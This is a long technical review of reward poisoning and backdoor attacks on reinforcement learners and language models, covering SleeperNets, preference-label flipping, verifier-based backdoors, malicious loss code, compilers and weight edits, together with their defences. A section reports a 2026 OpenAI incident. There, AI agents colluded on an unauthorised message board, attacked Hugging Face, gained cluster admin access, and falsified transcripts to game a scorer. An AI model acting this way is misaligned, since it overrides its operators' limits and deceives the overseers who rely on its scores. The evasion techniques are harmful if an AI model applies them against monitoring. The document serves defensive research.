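*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) establishes which linear environments are attackable. In a linear environment, the expected reward is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. The environment is attackable if an attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in nearly every episode while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This is possible exactly when some set of false weights leaves the rewards of the target actions unchanged and still makes those actions strictly the best. A standard optimisation program can check this condition for a given environment.

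Shared features can make the attack impossible. Suppose the environment has one feature, equal to 0.5 for the attacker's preferred action and 1 for the alternative, and each reward is the feature multiplied by a weight. The true weight is 0.8, so the rewards are 0.4 and 0.8. If the attacker leaves the first reward at 0.4, the weight must still be 0.8, which keeps the alternative's reward at 0.8. The attacker therefore can't make the alternative look worse. In such an environment, at least one standard algorithm resists any attack whose total tampering grows more slowly than the length of training, even though the algorithm wasn't designed to be robust.

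The result refines Zhang and colleagues' analysis and reproduces their upper threshold as a special case. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also approximated several deep learning tasks as linear environments and found that their test separated the easy targets from the hard ones. They caution that the guarantee applies to the approximation and may not hold for the original task.

### Altering rewards after the episode

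Neural networks can handle far more states than a table can, so many of the exact results no longer apply. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) showed in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* that attacks on these networks remain possible even when the attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm or the environment's dynamics. By changing the rewards at a small fraction of steps, they made several standard algorithms learn much worse policies in most of their tests. A backdoor is harder to train than this kind of sabotage, because the model must also keep performing well whenever the trigger is absent.

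Earlier backdoor attacks altered training one step at a time. The attacker added the trigger to what the learner observed, waited for its action, and recorded a fixed bonus or penalty as the reward. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved that this can fail however large the fixed amount is, partly because the attacker has to choose the reward before seeing what the action leads to.

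Suppose that, at $\gamma=0.9$, an ordinary action leads to later rewards worth 9, while the action the attacker wants ends the episode. If the attacker adds a bonus of 1 for the action it wants and a penalty of 1 for the ordinary one, the ordinary action is still worth 8 and the attacker's only 1. A larger bonus might work here but fail elsewhere, or it might teach the model to seek out triggered states for the extra reward.

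In SleeperNets, the attacker waits until the episode ends, then edits the stored record before the learner trains on it. By then the later rewards are known, so the attacker can cancel them. In this example, the ordinary action gets a false reward of −9, which reduces its total to 0, and the attacker's action gets 1. The attack also corrects the previous step's reward so that the edit doesn't change the apparent value of ordinary states.

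Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with versions of two step-by-step attacks, TrojDRL and BadRL, in six simulated environments. The table gives the average probability that the trained model took the attacker's action when the trigger was present.

| Environment | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging onto a highway | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| Robot navigation | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
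| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |
| Car racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Breakout (video game) | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Q*bert (video game) | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |

Models trained under SleeperNets kept at least 96.5% of the normal return on average, so their training curves would have shown little sign of the attack. Each figure averages only three runs at the better of two attack settings, and returns varied considerably in some environments. Still, the advantage of waiting also appeared when all three attacks used reward changes of the same size. In the highway task, SleeperNets passed 95% success by altering 0.25% of steps, while TrojDRL had to alter 2.5% to pass 90% and reduced the return by 11%.

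The attack altered as few as 0.001% of steps in Breakout and 0.0006% in bitcoin trading, or about one step in 170,000. It kept the rates this low by pausing while the backdoor worked every time and resuming when it weakened. An attacker therefore needs lasting access and a way to test the current model. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker must control the training process directly, and they recommend isolated training systems and better auditing.

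The false rewards can also be easy to spot. In a follow-up paper, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) reported that SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards between −5 and +6 in Q*bert, where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1. A one-line rule that flags rewards outside that genuine range would catch them without false alarms, and clipping all rewards to that range can make the attacks fail.

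Range checks are easy to run and worth having, but the follow-up also describes a way around them. The attacker finds steps with good outcomes, adds the trigger to the recorded observation, and replaces the recorded action with the one the attacker wants the learner to take. The learner then credits that action with a good outcome it didn't produce. This attack reached a 100% success rate in multiple environments while keeping every reward inside the normal range. Checking rewards alone is therefore not enough if someone can edit the rest of the record.

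### Guarantees when total corruption is limited

A defender who can't keep out every false reward can use a learner designed to tolerate some. The aim is to keep regret low without knowing which rewards are false. Here $T$ is the number of episodes or rounds, and $C$ is the total corruption, defined in some papers as the number of altered episodes and in others as the summed size of the changes. An ordinary learner with uncorrupted rewards typically has regret of about $\sqrt T$, so its average regret per episode shrinks as training continues.

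The first general guarantee for learning over multi-step episodes came from *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019). Ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the environment, regret grew as $C\sqrt T + C^2$. With a million episodes and 100 altered ones, that comes to 110,000. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) then removed the multiplication of $C$ by $\sqrt T$. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the bound to

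$$\sqrt T + C$$

or 1,100 in the same example. Their learner doesn't need to know $C$, which is important when the attacker is hidden. The bound covers environments small enough for a table. For linear environments, they matched it only with an algorithm that is too slow to be practical. Their efficient algorithm has regret of about $\sqrt{(1+C)T}$, or roughly 10,000 here.

Regret must depend to some extent on the attacker's budget, $C$. An attacker can make the best action look bad each time the learner tries it, until the budget runs out. If there are $d$ unrelated actions, the learner may have to try each of them about $C$ times before it can be sure that a poor record is real. In linear problems with $d$ features, regret must therefore grow at least as fast as $dC$.

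A weak attacker must choose its changes to the rewards before the learner picks an action, while a strong attacker sees the action first. The difference matters because many algorithms give extra weight to rewards from actions they rarely try. If an action has a 1% chance of selection, its observed reward may be multiplied by 100. A strong attacker can wait for those rounds and get 100 times the effect from each change. Anyone who can edit a reward log after the model has acted is a strong attacker in this sense.

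Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, recently settled how well a learner can do against such an attacker in one important setting. A linear bandit is a linear problem in which each choice stands alone, and in their version the true rewards may themselves change adversarially. The best earlier bound was $\sqrt{d^3T}+dC$. Di and Gu replaced the weights based on rarity with ones that limit how far any observation can shift an estimate, and obtained

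$$d\sqrt T + dC$$

which matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 features and a million rounds, the first term falls from a million, which guarantees nothing, to 100,000. Their learner has to know $C$ in advance, however, and for general sets of actions the method takes too much computation to use.

### The persistent attacker

These guarantees are useful only while $C$ is small compared with $T$. If an attacker alters a fixed share $\beta$ of episodes, $C$ equals $\beta T$. The best bound for tabular problems then limits average regret per episode to about $\beta + 1/\sqrt T$, and further training can't bring that limit below $\beta$. At $\beta = 1\%$, this is close to what Kearns and Li found for malicious examples. In a linear problem with $d = 100$ features, altering 1% of episodes makes $dC$ equal to $T$, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

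Robust learners still make the attacker's task harder. In the earlier two-action example, changes totaling 700 were enough to steer an ordinary learner that tried the better action only 1,000 times. With the same changes, a robust learner whose regret is about $\sqrt T + C$ could lose roughly 1,700 over a million steps. It would lose 600,000 if it chose the worse action almost every time, so the attacker would need changes totaling about that much to make it do so.

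That is a bigger obstacle for a dishonest user who has to submit each false rating separately than for someone who can edit the scoring code, because a single edit can alter a million rewards. $C$ measures the damage to the rewards, while the attacker's risk may depend more on the number of intrusions. The theory's limit on $C$ therefore has to come from something the attacker doesn't control.

Rescoring a random sample of rewards on a separate system could provide such a limit. If 1% of rewards were false, a sample of 500 would include at least one false reward more than 99% of the time. But low regret, like high average accuracy, doesn't rule out a backdoor. At the 0.0006% rate that SleeperNets reached in bitcoin trading, a sample of the same size would have only a 0.3% chance of including an altered step.

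## False rewards in the training of language models

A language model's reward depends on more people and software than the rewards in these simpler problems. User ratings, paid raters, preference datasets, reward models, verifiers and stored scores can all affect it. An attacker who controls one of these can still change the model, but a false reward can strengthen only behaviour that the model already sometimes shows.

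The group-relative method shows why. It learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so a group must contain some answers with the behaviour and some without it. If each of $G$ answers shows the behaviour with probability $p$, the chance of getting such a group is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With eight answers, that chance is 0.8% when $p$ is 0.1%, 7.7% when $p$ is 1%, and 99% when $p$ is 50%. Attackers who can't write the answers themselves therefore have to make the model produce the unwanted behaviour more often before a reward can reinforce it.

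### User ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user can change a language model just by choosing prompts and rating the replies, if the model is then trained on those ratings. The attacker gets the model to give a false answer in some attempts and a true one in others, then upvotes only the false ones. In tests of the first step, getting false answers, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time and Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, did so 68% of the time.

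The researchers then trained Zephyr on 2,000 simulated user ratings, 200 of which were poisoned. They used KTO, a method that makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely without a separate reward model. Zephyr chose a false statement about an invented animal over the correct one in 5% of multiple-choice trials before training and 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

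These figures probably overstate how fully the model adopted the false claims. Each question had only two options, so a model with no preference between them would choose the false one half the time. When the questions were open-ended, the model reverted to its original answers about the animal and the news, even when 40% of the 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, false content appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was much easier to instil, and 200 poisoned ratings were enough to put the chosen flaw in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to override facts it has learned.

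The reported effect also depended on the training method. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, it was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones.

A defender would see genuine model outputs with ratings that arrived in the normal way. But the prompts might look odd, and hundreds of ratings on one subject from a few accounts would be suspicious. The defender could limit how many ratings each account contributes to training, or ask other people to rate the same answers. Ordinary ratings give little protection by themselves, since 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice trials. An attacker with covert access could read the rules for discarding suspicious ratings and spread the false ones over enough accounts to avoid detection.

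### Paid raters and preference datasets

*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has a paid rater's access and can alter a small part of the preference data, but doesn't know the training settings. A broad kind of request, in many wordings, triggers the backdoor, so a search for one rare, repeated phrase would probably miss it. The attacker has to alter prompts as well as preferences. Raters who can only choose between two supplied answers can't alter the prompts, although they could still choose dishonestly.

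Having several people rate each comparison is a simple defence against dishonest raters. Suppose 5% of raters are dishonest and the developer assigns three at random to each comparison. If the honest raters agree, dishonest raters decide the result only when they are the majority, which happens in 0.7% of comparisons. When honest raters disagree, however, a single dishonest vote can decide the result, and raters disagree most on difficult cases. Using three raters also costs three times as much as using one, and it doesn't help if someone edits the result after the votes have been combined.

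An attacker who can edit the stored dataset doesn't need to recruit raters. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an attacker who flips labels so that the rejected answer becomes the preferred one. Their main results cover DPO on log-linear models, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of features plus a constant for each prompt.

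For comparison $i$, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two answers' features. Let $o_i$ be +1 if the rater preferred the first answer and −1 if the second, and let $\beta$ be a training setting. The model's current margin in favour of the first answer is $z_i=\beta\,d_i\cdot(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$, where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ holds the reference model's weights. The gradient of the loss is

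$$g_i=-\,o_i\,\beta\,\sigma(-o_i z_i)\,d_i, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Flipping the label reverses the sign and replaces $\sigma(-o_i z_i)$ with $\sigma(o_i z_i)$. Those two factors always add up to 1, so the gradient changes by exactly

$$\Delta g_i=o_i\,\beta\,d_i$$

whatever the current weights are. The attacker can calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts, then look for a set of flips whose effects add up to the desired total.

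That total depends on the weights the attacker wants. If $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the unaltered loss at those weights, training will settle there when the flips add up to $-g^\dagger$. Each feature vector has a length of at most 1, so one flip can contribute at most $2\beta$. The number of flips $K$ must therefore satisfy

$$K\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and a gradient of length 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. The attacker may need more, because the available comparisons may not combine in the right way, and finding the smallest set is computationally hard in general. In a neural network, a flip's effect also changes with the weights, so an attacker would benefit from reading the checkpoints.

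The bound seems to conflict with the finding that a fixed number of poisoned ratings can work in a much larger dataset. The gradient $g^\dagger$ sums contributions from all the comparisons, so it usually grows with the dataset. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that an attacker who adds comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. The results probably differ because the theory concerns control of the whole model, while the experiments changed one narrow behaviour that unrelated ratings do little to counteract.

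Flipping labels leaves the prompts, answers and dataset size unchanged. Honest raters often disagree, so a few hundred flips may look like ordinary disagreement. Asking new raters to judge a random sample would detect widespread tampering but, like rescoring, could easily miss 100 flips among 100,000 labels.

### From a corrupted reward model to a corrupted model

In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that poisoned human feedback could plant a universal jailbreak backdoor, triggered by a secret word, that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The poisoned feedback corrupted the reward model, which was then the usual source of rewards for language models.

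A corrupted reward model corrupts a language model only if it scores harmful answers highly when the trigger is present, the trigger appears in the prompts used for reinforcement learning, and the language model gives some harmful answers for the false reward to strengthen. If 100 of 10,000 prompts contain the trigger, and the model initially gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, then with eight answers per prompt, only about eight prompts in the first pass would produce a harmful answer to reinforce. Progress can speed up later, because each rewarded harmful answer makes others more likely.

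*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of planting a backdoor with 50 to 200 poisoned examples. Backdoors planted through a reward model had the lowest success rates, even though the attacker had poisoned both the reward model and the data for the later training stage. Fine-tuning on harmful answers needed the fewest examples.

An attacker with covert access might avoid the difficulty by replacing the reward model with one that more strongly favours the behaviour the attacker wants, or by adding the trigger to more prompts. A supplier could also deliver a reward model that is already corrupt. In any of these cases, the defender might see normal average scores and a language model that seems to be improving.

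Held-out audits test the reward model on comparisons that its trainers and suppliers have never seen. They work best against broad changes, such as a general preference for unsafe answers. A backdoor with a secret trigger would go undetected unless the test happened to contain that trigger. The broader backdoor in *GREAT* is harder to find by searching for a phrase, but an audit with varied prompts is more likely to trigger it by chance.

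Researchers can also inspect the reward model's internal features. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights on about 102,000 comparisons. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the reward model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. From 16,384 features, they picked those whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected answers and had GPT-4o rate their relevance to safety, which left 32. The highest-ranked feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory material.

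The same features can help an attacker choose which labels to flip. When Shi and colleagues flipped a small number of the comparisons that contributed most to safety, the reward model's safety score fell sharply and its score for general chat barely changed. Removing the comparisons that contributed least made the reward model safer. An audit of general helpfulness alone would miss the damage from flipped labels, but a separate safety test would reveal it. Inspecting features is less promising against a secret trigger. The method finds features by comparing answers in a dataset, so it is unlikely to single out a feature that responds to a phrase absent from that dataset.

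### A backdoor that leaves the verifier intact

Replacing the reward model with a verifier removes the preference data but doesn't prevent backdoors. Guo and colleagues' main attack adds prompts to the training set without changing the verifier. Each poisoned prompt combines a harmful request with an ordinary problem so that a model that refuses the request also leaves the problem unanswered. The verifier correctly rewards right answers and gives no credit for missing ones, so training teaches the model to comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger is present.

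The attack used 200 poisoned prompts in training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 examples, or about 2% of the data. The table gives the results for mathematics.

| Model | Harmful answers with trigger, before training | After ordinary training | After poisoned training | Mathematics score, ordinary / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1 / 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7 / 65.0 |
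| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5 / 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3 / 21.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9 / 38.1 |

Results for science and coding were similar, with harmful answers in 60.5% to 76.3% of triggered cases. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not on the size of the dataset. Without the trigger, the models refused harmful requests about as often as models trained on clean data.

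Guo and colleagues used stand-in models to choose the poisoned prompts, keeping those that the models sometimes complied with and sometimes refused. Without this selection, the attack's success rate on one benchmark fell from 64.5% to 47.8%, which is consistent with the earlier calculation about mixed groups.

The backdoor also generalised better than one planted by fine-tuning on harmful answers. On harmful agent and coding tasks unlike those in training, it worked 81.9% of the time, compared with 38.9% for fine-tuning with the same number of examples. Two defences designed for backdoors reduced the fine-tuned backdoor's success rate to between 23% and 29%, but left the reward-trained one at 57% and 61%.

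The trigger Guo and colleagues used consists of lengthy instructions, which a defender could find more easily than a single word. Their largest model had 14 billion weights, and the only behaviour they tested was overriding safety training. They therefore provide good evidence that an honest verifier can reward the wrong behaviour, but little about whether the method could instil a secret loyalty.

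A defender who checks only the verifier will find unchanged code and correct scores. An independent second score measures something else, such as whether the answer is harmful. Suppose that two of four answers comply and solve the problem, while the other two refuse. The verifier scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the second score subtracts 1 for harmful content, all four totals are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Subtracting 2 reverses the advantages, so training encourages refusal. None of the four defences that Guo and colleagues tried added a second score during training.

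### Stored scores

An attacker who can edit the stored scores doesn't need to deceive a rater, a reward model or a verifier. The defender would see ordinary answers and working graders, but some stored scores would differ from the ones the graders produced.

Scoring the answers again on a separate system can expose false rewards. This works best for verifiers, which should give the same result each time unless a test is unreliable or a time limit interferes. For a reward model, the defender needs a trusted copy, because a model swapped in by an attacker would repeat its false scores. Human judgements can't be recomputed, and honest raters can disagree.

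Rescoring can also fail if someone has falsified the record of what the model did, as agents at OpenAI tried to do in July 2026.

### The July 2026 OpenAI incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI was running the test internally with reduced safeguards, mostly on a research model that it didn't intend to release. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

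Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. Many already had the required answer but believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it legitimately.

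They therefore looked for ways to replace the programs under test, alter their transcripts or interfere with the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small-scale. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors used. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the investigators' transcripts differed from those logs.

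*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports no improvement in the evaluation score from the agents' efforts. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found the answer. Agents also put an altered test environment in a location from which later evaluations could have loaded it, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

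The three outside investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and studied events between 26 June and 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier events in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and they didn't check OpenAI's report. Most of what is known about the model's training therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

### Gaming a score and attacking a score

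Training uses rewards to update a model's weights, while people normally use evaluation scores to judge how capable or safe the model is. Tampering with an evaluation therefore isn't necessarily tampering with a reward. The July incident shows that agents will try to interfere with scoring, but not that they altered a reward used in training.

The difference is smaller in practice, because developers use evaluations to decide which checkpoints to keep and which models to release. Counting cheating as success can greatly distort those decisions. In a June 2026 evaluation, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle tasks lasting 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

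OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour before the incident. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Such attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The score no longer measured what OpenAI wanted, even though nobody had edited it. The no-free-lunch theorem applies equally to this kind of false reward and to one written by an intruder.

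Defenders still need to distinguish reward gaming from an outside attack. Training pushes a model that games its score towards whatever the grader rewards, so its recorded score tends to rise above its real performance. A second grader that measures the task properly can reveal this gap. An outside attacker may want a particular hidden behaviour and has a strong reason to keep the average score normal, so the second grader may not detect the backdoor until the trigger appears.

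Gaming can also spread without further effort from anyone, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. An outside attacker must keep supplying false rewards until the model has learned the behaviour. However, OpenAI's agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the grader, and the investigators found that the agents showed little interest in falsifying that reasoning. A human attacker would leave no such account in the model's transcripts.

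OpenAI's response includes extra reward models that penalise misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, and wider monitoring of the models' reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar attack.

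An extra reward model or monitor may also be easy to mislead. Wijk said that the AI tools the investigators used to analyse the transcripts were often swayed by the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Those tools used models similar to those under investigation. Running a second grader on a separate machine would make its scores harder to edit, but a misleading explanation could still distort them. A better second score would come from a different kind of grader that works from records the agent can't alter and judges the result before reading the agent's account of it.

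## Altered training code, gradients and saved weights

Training code turns losses or rewards into updates to the model. An attacker who can alter that code, the machines that run it or the weights it saves can change the model without altering any example or score, so honest graders and accurate records don't prevent this kind of attack.

### A second objective in the loss

The code that computes the loss handles the model, the examples and the labels, so it is a convenient place to add a backdoor. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) studies an attacker who controls only this code. The attacker might contribute it to an open-source package and never see the training data, the training run or the finished model.

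The altered code computes the ordinary loss for each batch. It then copies some of the examples in memory, adds the trigger, gives them the labels the attacker wants, and computes a second loss. The training program receives a weighted sum of the two:

$$\ell = \alpha_0\,\ell_{\text{main}} + \alpha_1\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}}$$

The stored dataset never contains a poisoned example. The attacker can also add a third term to the loss that penalises whatever a known backdoor detector tests for.

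Too much weight on the backdoor damages ordinary accuracy, and too little leaves the backdoor unlearned. An attacker who can't watch the run can't tune the weights by hand, so the code calculates them as training proceeds. It finds the gradient of each loss and chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha_0,\,\alpha_1}\ \lVert \alpha_0\nabla\ell_{\text{main}}+\alpha_1\nabla\ell_{\text{backdoor}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \alpha_0+\alpha_1=1,\ \ \alpha_0,\alpha_1\ge 0$$

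Suppose the main gradient is (2, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (0, 1). The best weights are 0.2 and 0.8, which give a combined gradient of (0.4, 0.8). A small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate. With equal weights, the main loss would fall four times as fast as the backdoor loss.

| Task | Trigger | Ordinary accuracy, without / with attack | Backdoor accuracy, without / with attack |
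|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | Small pixel pattern | 65.3% / 65.3% | 0% / 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | Single pixel | 69.1% / 68.9% | 0% / 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | Object in the scene | 69.1% / 68.7% | 0% / 99% |
| Counting faces | Single pixel | 87.3% / 86.9% | 4% / 62% |
| Judging film reviews | A person's name | 91.4% / 91.3% | 53% / 98% |

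The backdoored face counter identified four particular people when the trigger was present. The film-review model classified any review containing the trigger name as positive, so other people's unaltered reviews could activate the backdoor.

The automatic balancing helped only modestly. With fixed equal weights, a test model containing two backdoors had 94.5% ordinary accuracy, compared with 96.0% with balancing, and the backdoors still worked at least 93% of the time. An attacker with covert access could also adjust fixed weights after reading the results. All of these models were small, and the only language model had 82 million parameters.

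Attackers can use the same entry point for other purposes. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) describes an attack that alters the loss code and the model's structure, making it easier to find out which examples the model was trained on. Prabhu and colleagues list further targets in the code that sets initial weights, randomly transforms images or switches off parts of the network during training.

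### Checking the computation

Limiting the size of gradients gives little protection against altered loss code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested a defence that caps gradients and adds noise to them, strongly enough to counter ordinary poisoning of 1% of the data. The altered code still produced a backdoor that worked 99% of the time, because the code added the backdoor objective to every batch.

The extra calculations take time and memory. The attack code can reduce this overhead by waiting until training is nearly finished and then altering only 10% of the batches. A defender might notice the remaining slowdown, but only with a reliable record of how long the run should take.

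Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking the computational graph, the record of operations that lead from the inputs to the loss. The attack's second objective requires another pass through the model, which adds a branch to the graph. An expert checks and signs a correct graph in advance, and the training software compares it with the actual graph at every step, because an attack on only some of the steps can succeed.

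The check relies on two assumptions: the attacker can alter only the loss code, and nobody can tamper with the approved graph. Both assumptions are reasonable if the attacker is an outside contributor, but someone with covert access to the training cluster could change the optimiser, which applies the update, or disable the comparison.

Reading the source code can also expose the attack, but ordinary software tests may not. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that tests in three popular packages checked the shape of the loss but not its value. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) still describes such basic tests as common. Even a test of the value could miss attack code that stays inactive until the loss falls below a threshold.

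### Backdoors added by compilers

Before deployment, a compiler often translates a model into machine code for a particular processor. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor during this step by inserting a small detector that replaces the model's output when a trigger appears in the input. The model's weights stay the same. In tests, the backdoor worked every time and did not affect ordinary inputs.

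Retraining doesn't help, because the compiler adds the detector to whatever weights it receives. A signature on the compiled file proves only who signed it. Testing is unlikely to find the trigger by chance. A determined defender who knew the scheme might be able to search the text version's roughly 4.8 million possible patterns, but the image version had $2^{300}$, far too many to try.

In one compiled text model, the detector added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. Clifford and colleagues think the detector is generally intractable to find without knowing the attack precisely. Automated code analysis would miss it because it contains no ordinary programming error. A person reading the compiler's source line by line could find the malicious code, but only if the attacker put it in that source. Many users install a ready-made compiler and never see its source.

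Compiling a model can also activate a backdoor when no one has tampered with the compiler. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models whose backdoors appear only because compilation slightly changes the numerical results. Six such models behaved normally before compilation, and their triggers worked 100% of the time afterward. In a separate survey of 100 real-world models, the researchers found naturally occurring triggers in 31. Developers therefore need to test the compiled model as well as the original, although this would be unlikely to reveal ImpNet's trigger.

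### Edited and replaced weights

Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to weights a lower priority than poisoned data because they consider such changes easier to detect. Their examples are setting weights to zero, which leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise, which raises the loss well above the logged value. They are right about these crude changes, as long as the defender measures the loss again and the attacker hasn't altered the log.

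The argument is much weaker for edits that target one behaviour. A layer of a neural network multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If an attacker adds $\Delta$ to the matrix, the output becomes

$$(W+\Delta)x = Wx+\Delta x$$

A weight edit $\Delta$ leaves the outputs for ordinary inputs $x$ unchanged if $\Delta x = 0$. Suppose ordinary inputs have the form $(a, 0)$ and the trigger changes them to $(a, 1)$. Adding $(0, 5)$ to a row of weights then adds nothing to the ordinary output and 5 to the triggered one. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a constraint of this kind to plant a backdoor that overrides a language model's safety training. Real inputs vary far more than those in this example, so the edit may also change the outputs for ordinary inputs unlike those used to calculate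 it.

Planting a backdoor by editing a model's saved weights no longer takes much skill. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), an inexpensive language model did this to models of up to 3 billion weights, using one consumer graphics card, 16.5 minutes and $1.74. The triggers worked up to 99.2% of the time. Routine benchmarks missed the edits, partly because opposite changes in the answers can cancel out in an overall accuracy score. Broader tests revealed more, as some edits that appeared to have no side effects on Yelp reviews had side effects of 8.75 to 10.5 percentage points on film reviews. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) also reports that a general-purpose language model could add backdoors by editing weights directly, with little loss of normal performance.

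*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studied edits to 18 models with up to 31.3 billion weights. One edited copy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, behaved very much like the original on reference prompts, but comparing their weights directly revealed a large outlier.

Banerjee and Aarne's claim therefore holds best when the defender has an untouched copy, because comparing against it reveals any edit, however subtle. A model trained on poisoned data has no correct set of weights to compare it with. Without an untouched copy, a targeted edit may be just as hard to notice as poisoning.

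Banerjee and Aarne worry about model swaps. A replacement the attacker trained separately can have a normal loss and no odd-looking weights. They recommend checksums and signed checkpoints. A hash recorded when the system saves a checkpoint will expose a swap before the system loads the checkpoint again, as long as the attacker can't also change the recorded hash. If the ByteDance allegations are true, comparing the altered text model with its publisher's hash would have exposed the tampering.

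Hashes don't detect changes an attacker makes to the weights in memory before the system saves them, because the recorded hash matches the altered weights. Model merging gives attackers a good opportunity to make such changes because it produces no loss curve, but a defender can quickly repeat the merge on a separate machine and compare the results.

| Attack | Survives a review of source code? | Survives a comparison of hashes? | Survives retraining? |
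|---|---|---|---|
| Altered loss code | Not if reviewers read the code that actually ran | Not if they compare that code with an approved version | Not if the defender starts again with clean code |
| Malicious compiler | Yes, unless reviewers can find it in the compiler's source | Yes, if the publisher's own version is compromised | Yes |
| Edited or replaced checkpoint | Yes | Not if an independent hash predates the change | Not if the defender starts from scratch |

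Starting from scratch is expensive, and fine-tuning on clean data is a poor substitute, as Boisvert and colleagues' compromised base models showed.

### One dishonest machine among many

Large training runs divide each batch among many machines, called workers. Each worker computes a gradient on its share, and the system averages the gradients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one dishonest worker can set this average to any value. In computing, a "Byzantine" machine is one that may send anything.

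Suppose nine honest workers send gradients that average 1, so their total is 9. An attacker who controls a tenth worker can make the overall average −100 by sending −1,009, which brings the total to −1,000. The same calculation works for every weight in the model. A cap on the gradient's length would shorten the step, but the attacker would still control its direction.

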